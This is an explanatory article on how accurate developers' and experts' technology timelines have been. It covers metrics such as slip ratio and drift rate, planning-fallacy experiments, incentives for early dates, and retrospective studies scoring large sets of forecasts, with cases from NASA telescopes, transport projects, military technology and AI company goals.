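# How far off researchers say a technology is, and how long it takes: fusion, batteries, drugs and AI

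## What a stated horizon is and how to score one

Developers of new technologies often say how many years remain before their work arrives. A battery company gives its investors a launch year, a medical researcher gives a reporter a rough number of years, and an AI laboratory may name a month. Other people plan around these forecasts, so their accuracy matters. They are hard to check because forecasters mean different things by "arrive" and by the date itself.

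The horizon "five to 10 years" turns up so often that it has become a joke. Slate's *In Technology, Everything Is Always “Five to 10 Years Away”* (2017) lists 81 predictions, nearly all with that horizon, which the online magazine gathered from press releases and technology articles dating back to the 1990s, plus one from June 1987. They include predictions about liquid fuel from coal, holographic storage, norovirus vaccines and online grocery shopping. Slate explains the phrase as a hedge, since the date is close enough to excite people but too far off for almost anyone to come back and check. A blogger had made the same complaint about futurists in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The future is now or really really soon* (2008).

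A milestone is the event a claim is about, such as a working demonstration or a first sale. The target date is when the claim says the milestone will happen, and the stated horizon is the number of years from the day someone makes the claim to the target date. For example, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that self-driving cars would be a reality for "ordinary people" in less than five years. The stated horizon was five years at most, and the target date was September 2017.

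Scoring a range requires a convention, because the result depends on which figure is used. If a developer promises something in five to ten years and delivers it after nine, the wait was nearly double the lower figure but within the upper one. Some entries in Slate's list have no upper figure. In 2009 Exxon Mobil and the geneticist Craig Venter said commercially viable oil from algae was "at least" five to ten years off, so no delay could prove them wrong.

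### Which milestone?

A technology passes several milestones on its way into the world. Someone shows that the principle works, then builds a prototype, then (for a drug or an aircraft) wins approval, then sells the first unit, and wide use comes last if it comes at all. People in Slate's list gave the same horizon for every one of these steps:

| Milestone | What the speaker expected in five to ten years |
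|---|---|
| First experimental version | Computers made solely from thin-film chips (Scott Rickert, 1987) |
| Version ready for tests in people | Implants for balance disorders (Charley Della Santina and Daniel Merfeld, 2006) |
| Approval | Injections of leg-muscle cells to strengthen the heart (John Fakunding, 2004) |
| First sale | Carbon-nanotube membranes for purifying water (Jason Holt, 2006) |
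| Wide use | Virtual reality becoming commonplace (Mark Zuckerberg, 2014) |

That could be reasonable if each speaker were one step short of the milestone. We would also expect it if the phrase carried very little information.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found that 13 innovations, including the car, the mobile phone and the cash machine, took between 20 and almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread commercial use. They had to define widespread commercial use themselves because researchers do not agree on a definition. Some treat an energy source as established at about 1% of world supply, while others time its growth from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. A technology can also reach the market without being widely adopted. Small modular nuclear reactors are close to commercial availability,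 for example, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) notes that their prospects still depend on whether communities accept them. The web comic xkcd has a table of what researchers mean by their horizons, and its entry for "five years" begins "I've solved the interesting research problems. The rest is just business".

So a claim can be right about one milestone and wrong about the next. Virtual reality headsets became a consumer product, as many people had predicted, but in 2017 Slate judged that at about $360 they were still too expensive for most people. A 1997 *Wired* piece correctly predicted that film fans would download movies within five to ten years, but wrongly predicted that the retailer Reel.com would be among the first to offer them.

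The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, deals with this by dating the steps separately. For a robot that can find its way around almost any US home, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He dates driverless taxis by the number of cities they serve. He has still had to keep deciding what counts as the technology he predicted. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can send a car instructions when it has trouble, and in 2018 Brooks had meant cars that needed no such help. He now accepts the weaker version for one of his predictions. The term "flying cars" is now used for electric helicopters without wheels.

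Loose wording tends to help whoever gave the figure. In *How Much Does a Vacation Cost?*, the software researcher Magne Jørgensen describes a project that cost very close to its estimate despite a major change of scope. The specification was so vague that the team could deliver less than it had intended and still meet the specification. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser also lists vagueness among the obstacles to scoring old forecasts.

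### What kind of date?

Even with a clear milestone, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a date is a forecast, an internal goal, a promise to funders, or an estimate that holds only if the funding arrives.

Jørgensen gives the example of three families who each estimated that a holiday in Paris would cost $3,500 and each spent about $4,000. Family A had looked up what similar families spend and thought they had an even chance of going over. Their forecast was a little low. The overrun of about $500 was a disaster only for family B, who had actually expected to spend $2,500 and had added a large buffer because they had no credit cards. They ran out of cash and had to borrow from their embassy. In family C, the mother had chosen a low figure to limit the others' spending, and she thought it had worked.

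Professionals are no clearer about what their estimates mean. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 software developers what they had meant by the working hours they had just estimated. Of these, 37% meant the time they would need if they met almost no problems, or no major ones. Another 27% meant the most likely figure, 9% meant a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and 5% meant a figure they were as likely to exceed as to come in under. The rest found it hard to say or meant something else. Developers within a single company disagreed about as much as the whole group did. They were estimating effort rather than calendar dates, but "it will take five years" is ambiguous in the same way.

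NASA is unusual in writing the distinction down. Under its *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025), a project costing more than $250 million gets two agreements. The external commitment to Congress and the White House budget office normally has a 70% chance of meeting both cost and schedule, while the internal agreement with the project's manager normally has at least a 50% chance. For the Roman space telescope, the external commitment was a launch by May 2027. In April 2026 NASA announced that the team was aiming for early September, and the telescope launched on 30 August, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Lifts Off* (2026) reported. That was roughly nine months ahead of the commitment and a few days ahead of the team's target.

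A working date can also be one that nobody expects to meet. In early 2020 the managers of the James Webb Space Telescope were working towards a launch in March 2021 but gave themselves a 12% chance of meeting that date, according to a report by Congress's auditors that NASA Watch quoted. Webb launched in December 2021. Scoring March 2021 as a failed forecast would misrepresent what the managers believed. Similarly, SpaceNews reported that NASA kept September 2026 as the public date for Artemis 3, then a planned Moon landing, when it gave the lander a 70% chance of being ready by February 2028.

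People can easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The roboticist Howie Choset said in 2006 that snake-like rescue robots might need another five to ten years, "depending on funding", and a headline writer would keep only the number. The Roman telescope also depended on funding. The Trump administration proposed terminating it in 2025, but Congress paid for it anyway. If Congress had agreed to the termination, Roman would have missed its date for reasons unrelated to the engineers' judgement. It is fair to void a claim when its condition fails, as one would a bet on a cancelled match, but this gives developers a ready excuse for missed dates. A scorer can reduce this problem by reporting the result both with and without the voided claims.

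The same date can be presented first as a goal and later as a forecast. In autumn 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, presented a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 as a goal and added that "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave March 2028 again, this time as an "internal belief", which is the language of forecasting. They also described a weaker milestone, that AI systems may by then do "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff.

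### Slip ratio and drift rate

Two numbers describe how a date fared. The slip ratio compares the time a project took with the time its developers said it would take:

slip ratio = (delivery date − date of claim) ÷ (target date − date of claim)

A ratio of 1 means the technology arrived on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as stated. Some technologies arrive early, which gives a ratio below 1. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher on Slate's list, remarked that a month before the program AlphaGo appeared, most experts would have said a computer victory over the world champion at Go was five to ten years away.

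The drift rate needs no delivery, only two claims about the same milestone at different times:

drift rate = (later stated horizon − earlier stated horizon) ÷ (years between the claims)

If the target date stays the same, the horizon shrinks by a year every year, so the drift rate is −1. At a drift rate of 0, the target date gets a year later every year, as in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Below −1, the target date is getting earlier, and above 0, the horizon is growing.

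A hypothetical project's developers say in 2015 that it is five years away, in 2018 that it is four, and in 2021 that it is three. They deliver it in 2026.

| Date of claim | Stated horizon | Target date | Time actually taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 years | 2020 | 11 years | 2.2 |
| 2018 | 4 years | 2022 | 8 years | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 3 years | 2024 | 5 years | 1.7 |

The horizon fell by one year in every three, a drift rate of −1/3, so the target date slipped by two years in every three. An outsider could have worked that out in 2018, eight years before a slip ratio could be calculated. If the trend had continued from 2021, the last three years on the schedule would have taken nine calendar years and the project would have arrived in 2030, four years later than it did.

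The Webb telescope is a real case with almost the same drift. Explain xkcd's *2014*, a wiki page about a comic on the telescope's delays, has a table of the planned launch dates in each year from 1997. In 1997 the launch was planned for ten years later but took 24, a slip ratio of 2.4. The 2008 plan allowed six years for what took 13, a ratio of about 2.2. A straight line through the planned dates up to 2018 has a slope of about two thirds, so the drift rate was about −1/3. The comic's author extended the line to a launch in late 2026, but Webb launched on 25 December 2021. The drift had been uneven. The planned date did not change from 1997 to 1998, moved by two years or more between 2010 and 2011, and hardly moved after 2018, when little was left to do except test and ship the telescope. A drift rate is therefore good evidence that a schedule is unsound, but extending a straight line through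 the planned dates is a poor way to pick a new one.

Both measures have quirks. A one-year job that takes two years has the same slip ratio as a ten-year job that takes twenty, though the delays are one year and ten. Rounding also matters for short forecasts. Webb's June 2018 plan has a ratio of 1 in whole years, with three promised and three taken, but a ratio of nearly 1.3 when calculated from the actual dates. The score also depends on which claim one picks. NASA's rules call for a new baseline once development costs exceed the commitment by 30%, and scoring a project only against its latest baseline makes it look far more punctual than scoring it against its original baseline.

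### From one claim to a record

Leaving out unfinished projects is the easiest way to get an average over many claims wrong, because it removes the slowest cases and makes the average delay look shorter than it is. Suppose that ten developers each said in 2016 that they were five years away, and that someone checks in 2026. Four have delivered, after five, six, eight and nine years, so their slip ratios average 1.4. The other six have taken ten years so far, so each has a ratio of at least 2 and rising. Counting them at that minimum lifts the average to 1.76, and the median is at least 2. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, so they record each one's survival time as "at least this long" instead of deleting the patient.

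The bias is worst for recent claims. A ten-year prediction made in 2023 can have come true by 2026 only if the technology arrived at least seven years early. Abandoned projects need a separate count because they will never have a delivery date to put into the formula. Gross and colleagues chose only innovations that had succeeded, so their range of 20 to almost 70 years applies only to successful technologies and doesn't show how many others failed.

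Collections of famous blunders are flawed in a different way, because nobody knows how many claims they came from. Twenty notorious failures could be 80% of 25 predictions or 1% of 2,000. To get a failure rate, a researcher has to gather claims by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and only then look up the outcomes. Slate searched for a phrase instead of for failures, which is better, but it aimed to illustrate a cliché and never counted how many of the 81 came true. It also warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

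A hit rate, the share of claims that came true, means little unless we know how hard the claims were to get right. In 2018 Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right by a wide margin. He recalls people taking offence at his pessimism, so the claim can't have seemed obvious to everyone. Still, a "no earlier than" claim comes true whether the event is late or never happens, and where most things run late, a person can get many hits by always predicting "not yet". Two of his claims with a latest date look much weaker. He predicted more-than-weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and they are not happening. He also predicted that a big city would close a large area to human drivers by 2031, and he now says that prediction is in "grave danger".

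Scoring a simple rule on the same claims avoids this problem. If 95 of 100 announced products miss their target dates, a rule that always says "late" scores 95%, and an analyst who scores 90% does worse than the rule. If the same rule scores only 30% on another set of claims, an analyst who scores 60% on that set has twice the rule's score.

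## Why people give dates that are too early: experiments and incentives

Scientists and writers often underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many of their own schedules. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this habit the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that became a journal article in 1979.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people underestimate how long a job will take because they usually think through its parts (the "internal approach") instead of asking how long similar jobs took (the "external approach"). The internal approach goes wrong because a project can be late for many reasons, each of them unlikely. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. Wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, they wrote, but people often underestimate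 even when they are penalized for it.

### Predicted and actual dates

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the error in a series of studies with university students. They first telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in. They also asked when they would hand it in if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

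| Estimate | Average number of days predicted | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a slip ratio of 1.6 against their best guesses. Fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true average was higher. Students who gave later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77), so the guesses roughly predicted who would finish first, but the typical guess was about three weeks too early.

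The result was the same for everyday tasks. Another 104 students named tasks they meant to finish within a week. Schoolwork took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and tasks such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days against 5.0. On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish the schoolwork by their predicted date, and 37% did. The half who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

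Deadlines set by someone else were a better guide to when students would finish than the students' own predictions. On average, students had 12.9 days until the deadline, expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

People often estimate the length of short tasks without bias, and they overestimate some of them. Underestimation is more typical of larger jobs. In software projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun is about 20%.

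### Ignoring the past or misremembering it

Buehler and colleagues asked students to talk aloud while predicting when they would finish their work. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3% were about obstacles that might come up, and 1% were about problems they had had before. When the students explained why they had missed an earlier date, they gave more temporary and more specific reasons than when they explained why a friend had. The researchers give the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on visiting in-laws, and so expects to finish everything on a weekend without visitors.

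Reminding people when they usually finish work did little by itself to correct their predictions. In another experiment, 123 students had to complete a one-hour computer tutorial within one or two weeks. Those who received no reminder expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, but they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and to describe how that might happen. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, with a typical error of 1.9 days against 1.8 for students with no reminder. The average was accurate because some students were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic.

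The psychologist Michael Roy argues instead, in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014), that people consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Experiments with origami support this. Students who had never folded a paper rabbit expected three to take 20 minutes, but they took 11. Others folded three rabbits first and then guessed that it had taken 10 minutes, when it had taken 13.5. With practice, students also began to underestimate how long future rabbits would take. If people simply imagined everything going well, we would expect the newcomers to be the most optimistic.

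Memory bias should also disappear when people are given the real figures. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had actually taken on an earlier counting or writing task. In a third experiment, at places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades, they told people how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments, a better result than in the tutorial experiment, probably because these people had measured times to work from. The tutorial students had only their memories, which would have misled them, since they finished several days before the deadline, much earlier than they said they usually did.

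The two accounts can both be true, and Roy accepts that motives sometimes matter. Neither was tested on anything like a ten-year development programme. The memory account also fits poorly with technologies that have no predecessor, because people facing a new task tended to overestimate how long it would take. It fits better where developers have done similar work before. Gunther Tichy found that top experts were the most overoptimistic in technology surveys, which is compatible with the memory account, but top experts may also have the most to gain from funding.

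### Do outsiders do better?

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay popular on the forum LessWrong, recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken. The experiments only partly support this advice.

Buehler and colleagues showed 123 new students details about someone who had done the computer tutorial without a reminder, including the deadline and that person's own prediction. These observers expected the tutorial to take 8.5 days, while the people doing it predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers were therefore too pessimistic, and no more accurate than the people doing the work. About half of the observers mentioned the person's track record, but almost none of the people doing the work had mentioned their own. Observers who saw only the person's plans still predicted 8.0 days, so the track record cannot fully explain their caution.

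Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, found no such difference. They sat 106 pairs of students at a table and tossed a coin to decide who would work and who would watch. Some of the pairs predicted how long the job would take:

| Task | Worker's prediction | Observer's prediction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 250 sheets of paper | 5.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
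| Checking a page for spelling mistakes | 5.5 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

The median worker and the median observer made the same kind of mistake on each task. The workers had some idea whether they would be faster or slower than other people, but the observers had none. Of five earlier studies that Roy and colleagues reviewed, two found that observers gave later dates and three found no difference in bias. In one of those three, about software, people working on the project were more accurate than outsiders.

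Being an outsider seems to matter less than having a record of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine such a record with the expert's own view. The analyst picks a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and finds out how those cases turned out. The expert then makes an estimate, and the analyst moves it towards the class average according to how well such estimates have predicted outcomes:

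corrected estimate = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. If a team estimates four years, similar projects took ten years on average, and r is 0.5, the corrected estimate is seven years. If r were zero, the corrected estimate would be ten years, whatever the team's estimate was.

Choosing the class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant record. They also noted that projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by absolute cost. The slip ratio makes delays comparable in the same way, so a battery and a drug can go in the same class, though they may not belong together.

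### Numbers that stick

People also start from whatever figure they have heard and adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin for delays rarely fixes a schedule because the new figure stays too close to the old one.

Aranda's master's thesis at the University of Toronto found that a suggested answer changed people's software estimates, and that they were too confident in the result. Mair and Shepperd (2014) gave high or low figures to 410 people across seven experiments, and these anchors accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their estimates. A training workshop also had a large effect on the estimates. Research reviewed in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) found that simply telling professionals to disregard a number does not work. A label can also act as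 an anchor, as developers gave different estimates for the same job depending on whether it was called a "minor extension" or "new functionality".

Most of these experiments offered no reward for being right. In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018) paid people both for accurate estimates and for their work. The task was to judge comparisons between two-digit numbers until they had 400 correct answers. Before the first round, the researchers asked some of them whether the task would take more or less than a certain number of minutes. Low and high figures both shifted the estimates. Participants then repeated the task twice without hearing the figure again or learning how accurate they had been. In the third round, the high figure still had an effect, but the effect of the low one was no longer statistically significant. People who had heard no figure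 stayed close to their own first guess. The average of past times was more accurate than the participants' estimates.

Anchoring produces early dates only when the anchor is early, but it often is, because customers and managers usually want things soon. Anchoring may also help explain why dates keep slipping. A team that starts from its last announced date and adjusts too little will have to announce another delay, much as the Webb telescope's managers did for two decades.

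### Dates that bring in money

People can have a motive for giving an early date without lying. Roy and colleagues describe a study in which taxpayers who expected a refund predicted that they would file sooner than other people, but filed no earlier. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, in *The social implications of planning*, suggested that people give early dates partly to look competent, and they found more bias when people predicted in front of others. But an audience made no clear difference in Roy's counting task. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, people estimating in a group also tend to focus on their own skills and those of their team-mates. It may therefore be safer to collect individual forecasts and combine them.

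*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) argues that promises about a technology help to create it, because they attract money, recruits and partners. *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (van Lente and Rip, 1998) traces one such case, in which a label used by advocates became a recognised field with its own research programmes. A near date helps to attract support because investors and partners have to decide now. The evidence, mostly case histories, shows that promises bring in resources. It doesn't show whether the people making the promises believed them, because an honest optimist can raise money just as well as a cynic.

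The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg goes further and says that promoters of large projects misstate their figures on purpose. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun was 28%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as forecasters learn. Martin Wachs had already reported more direct evidence in *When Planners Lie with Numbers* (1989), where planners and consultants described pressure to revise forecasts until a project looked worthwhile.

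These studies concern costs and passenger numbers more than dates, but famous projects have missed their deadlines as well as their budgets. The Sydney Opera House took 16 years instead of about six and cost $102 million instead of $7 million. Buehler and colleagues mention this example, and they accept that promoters may skew their figures to win political approval.

The pattern in Flyvbjerg's data could arise without deceit. The students' errors were also mostly in one direction, and the students had no incentive to mislead anyone. Planners could also fail to learn from past errors without being deceitful. Lorko and colleagues point out that planners often move to another project before the current one ends, and that firms blame delays on the weather or bad luck, so the planners may never find out how wrong they were.

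Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that selection can produce the same pattern even when forecasters are unbiased. Suppose five teams propose a machine that would take any of them ten years to build. Their honest estimates are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, which are right on average. A funder who picks the earliest date expects to wait six years but waits ten, a slip ratio of 1.7. Wachs's interviews are therefore stronger evidence of deliberate misstatement than the overruns are.

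Flyvbjerg's remedy works whichever explanation is right, because the promoter no longer controls the estimate. He turned Kahneman and Tversky's external approach into a procedure called reference class forecasting. In guidance for Britain's transport department in 2004, he and the consultancy COWI advised adding 40% to a rail project's budget for a 50% chance that the increased budget would be enough, and 57% for an 80% chance.

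### Telling error from strategy

A single missed date is consistent with every explanation, so an outsider needs a series of missed dates to tell the explanations apart. Honest errors should shrink when developers get prompt, measured feedback, as a team does when it finishes a similar product every year. A team that waits 20 years for a single result may not improve. People making honest errors should also give the same dates in private as in public.

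If developers give early dates strategically, those dates should cluster around funding rounds and budget votes, and stay early however much feedback the developers receive. Internal documents should show later dates or low confidence, although this gap can also come from an ambitious working target, as it did with Webb. Clustering alone is weak evidence because companies publish more plans of every sort when they are raising money. Stronger evidence would be the same company giving an earlier target date just before a funding round than it gives a few months afterwards. Even then, the company may have made the date conditional on the money, as fusion programmes often have.

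If dates are too early because of which proposals funders choose, rejected proposals should contain later dates than funded ones. This is hard to check because funders seldom publish rejected proposals.

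## Studies that scored large sets of technology forecasts

The experiments on the planning fallacy lasted only days or weeks, so researchers have had to find and check old predictions to learn whether ten-year forecasts are less reliable than two-year ones. One of the largest such projects began at the US Defense Department, which wanted to know how accurate technology forecasts usually are so that it could judge new forecasting methods.

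### Near the date or not

The Tauri Group, an American analysis firm, first checked about 300 forecasts for the department and then extended the work in a 2012 study by Carie Mullins. According to New Space Economy, a space-industry website, the team went through 300 documents from government, industry, universities and other public sources and extracted 2,279 forecasts. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, meaning that they named a technology, an event and a time frame. The team then looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, and found enough to verify 1,055 forecasts, about half of those it could assess.

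The firm counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the target date by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, which means a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of each forecast, including the forecasting method, the kind of technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the length of the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, quote the study's success rates, which were about 38–39% for forecasts of one to five years and of six to ten years, but only 14% for forecasts of 11 years or more.

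The 30% rule can't explain this drop, because it allows longer forecasts a larger error. A two-year forecast could be off by only about seven months, while a 20-year forecast could be off by six years. It is less clear where the decline begins. In the larger 2012 sample, short-term forecasts were more accurate than both medium-term and long-term ones.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on longer horizons. For this study, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports written between 1964 and 2000, and verified 435 of them. They covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. This time the success rate hardly changed with the horizon:

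| Stated horizon | Forecasts verified | Success rate | Rough rate for random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 10% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 16% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 29% |

The last column is a rough calculation from Mullins's assumptions. Mullins supposed that an event could happen at any point in a 59-year period and calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time overall. But a random guess is more likely to succeed at longer horizons, because the window is wider. A ten-year forecast has a six-year window, which is about 10% of the period, and a 30-year forecast has an 18-year window, or about 31%. The forecasters beat random dates by 24 percentage points at ten years and by about seven at more than 20. The 59-year period is arbitrary, but with a longer or shorter one, a 30-year forecast would still be three times as likely as a ten-year forecast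 to succeed by chance. So skill could fall sharply at longer horizons even though success rates stay level.

The two samples also had different success rates for long forecasts. In the 2018 study, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 14% of the long-range forecasts in the earlier work. One possible reason is that Muehlhauser had picked the reports in the 2018 study partly for their careful analysis. Among those reports, NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68% on 28 forecasts, while a 1964 study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had 16% on 61. Success rates in this sample varied much more by report than by how far ahead the forecasts looked.

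### Late, early or never

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same in 2018. These results seem to contradict the experiments on the planning fallacy and the common belief that every technology arrives later than predicted.

Most of the contradiction disappears once we count the events that never happened. Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had taken place, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis and left out 187. Of those 236 forecasts, 152 were successes, so the other 84 events happened outside the allowed window. If those 84 divided evenly, about 42 events came too early, about 42 came too late, and 187 had not happened at all. Late or missing events would then outnumber early ones by more than five to one. The true imbalance is smaller because some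 of the 187 were forecasts about things like economic growth in a particular year, which can be wrong but not late. Mullins had also already removed 12 late events as outliers because they missed their forecast dates by more than 23 years.

The scoring also made some forecasts look too cautious. In notes on the Open Philanthropy website, Muehlhauser explains that the study treated nearly every statement as a claim about when something would first happen, even if the forecaster only meant that it would be true in a certain year. For example, in 1975 NASA described the antennas that its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast was scored as wrong by 13 years. The RAND study had a similar problem. It predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka dates from 1942. Forecasts that nothing would change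 often received a timing error of zero, which also pulled the average error towards zero.

Even if the finding of balance is correct, we can infer little from it about developers' promises. The reports in the 2018 study came from bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, and most forecast what the world as a whole would do. The planning fallacy is about people's estimates for their own work. A UN economist has no prototype to finish or investors to reassure, and so has less reason than a developer to lean towards an early date.

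### Forecasts for a fixed year

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to score the list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight people with scientific backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

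About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best-rated included widespread use of computers in business, cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years before 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could assume the trend would continue.

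Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar pattern in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s works ranging from a think-tank report to a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They left out vague statements and removed the writers' caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether a tested system existed anywhere in the world, or was on sale or in experimental use. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

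Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Three teams therefore agree about computing despite using different forecasts and scoring rules, which makes this the best-supported result in these studies. Albright's explanation also fits the Tauri Group's finding that forecasters did better when they extended a measured trend. That explanation would not apply to a computing milestone without a measured trend.

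The score of 0.76 for forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead can't be compared directly with the 14% success rate for forecasts of 11 years or more, because they are based on different tests of success. A military forecast from 1996 passed if the system existed at any time up to 2020, even if it had appeared in 1998. Under the Tauri Group's rule, the system would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti take the 0.76 as evidence that long-range forecasting works, but predicting whether a system will exist by 2020 is much easier than predicting when it will arrive. If the technology is already close, a longer horizon makes the first kind of prediction easier still.

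The result also depends heavily on the definition of accuracy. When Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if its subject was still a promising area of active research, accuracy rose to 89%. By that standard, a forecast could count as correct even if researchers had been saying for 30 years that the weapon was ten years away. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they give the accuracy as 76% or better, depending on the definition. They did not test how many important technologies the forecasters had failed to predict, which they say matters just as much.

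### Experts and Delphi surveys

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. That would support trusting an engineer's account of what is possible but not the engineer's estimate of the date.

The 2018 study did not replicate this result. In its statistical analysis, about a third of the events experts predicted took place, compared with two thirds of those predicted by extending a numerical trend. Under the 30% rule, the success rates were 17% for experts and 49% for trends. This is weak evidence against experts in general, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study. The comparison was in effect between that document and three others.

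The RAND study was an early Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the earlier answers each time. The predicted events that happened came six years early on average. This is weak evidence that the experts were too cautious, because the average covers only 19 of 58 forecasts and some of the predicted inventions already existed when the study was done.

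In a 2004 article on over-optimism among experts, Gunther Tichy examined which respondents in a Delphi survey gave the earliest dates. Those who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic, and people in business were more optimistic than academics or officials. Tichy thought that top experts were too involved in their technologies and underestimated how hard it would be to produce them and get people to adopt them. This is a good reason to include people from neighbouring fields in a survey. The result does not show how early the experts' dates were, because that requires comparing them with what happened.

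Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys since the early 1970s, which makes Japan a good place to compare forecasts with outcomes. Researchers at HSE, a university in Moscow, checked past forecasts and found that medium-term ones had low accuracy, while forecasts for technologies at an earlier stage of research or a later stage of adoption were much more accurate. Alexey Sukharev, an expert at the university's Foresight Centre, suggests that many technologies between these stages fail to reach the market for economic rather than technical reasons. Predicting which of several similar technologies will win is also hard. For example, experts struggled to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen ones.

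If this is right, forecasts may be least reliable when a technology works in the laboratory but nobody yet knows whether it will sell, so accuracy would not simply fall with each added year. Developers also most need to raise money at that stage.

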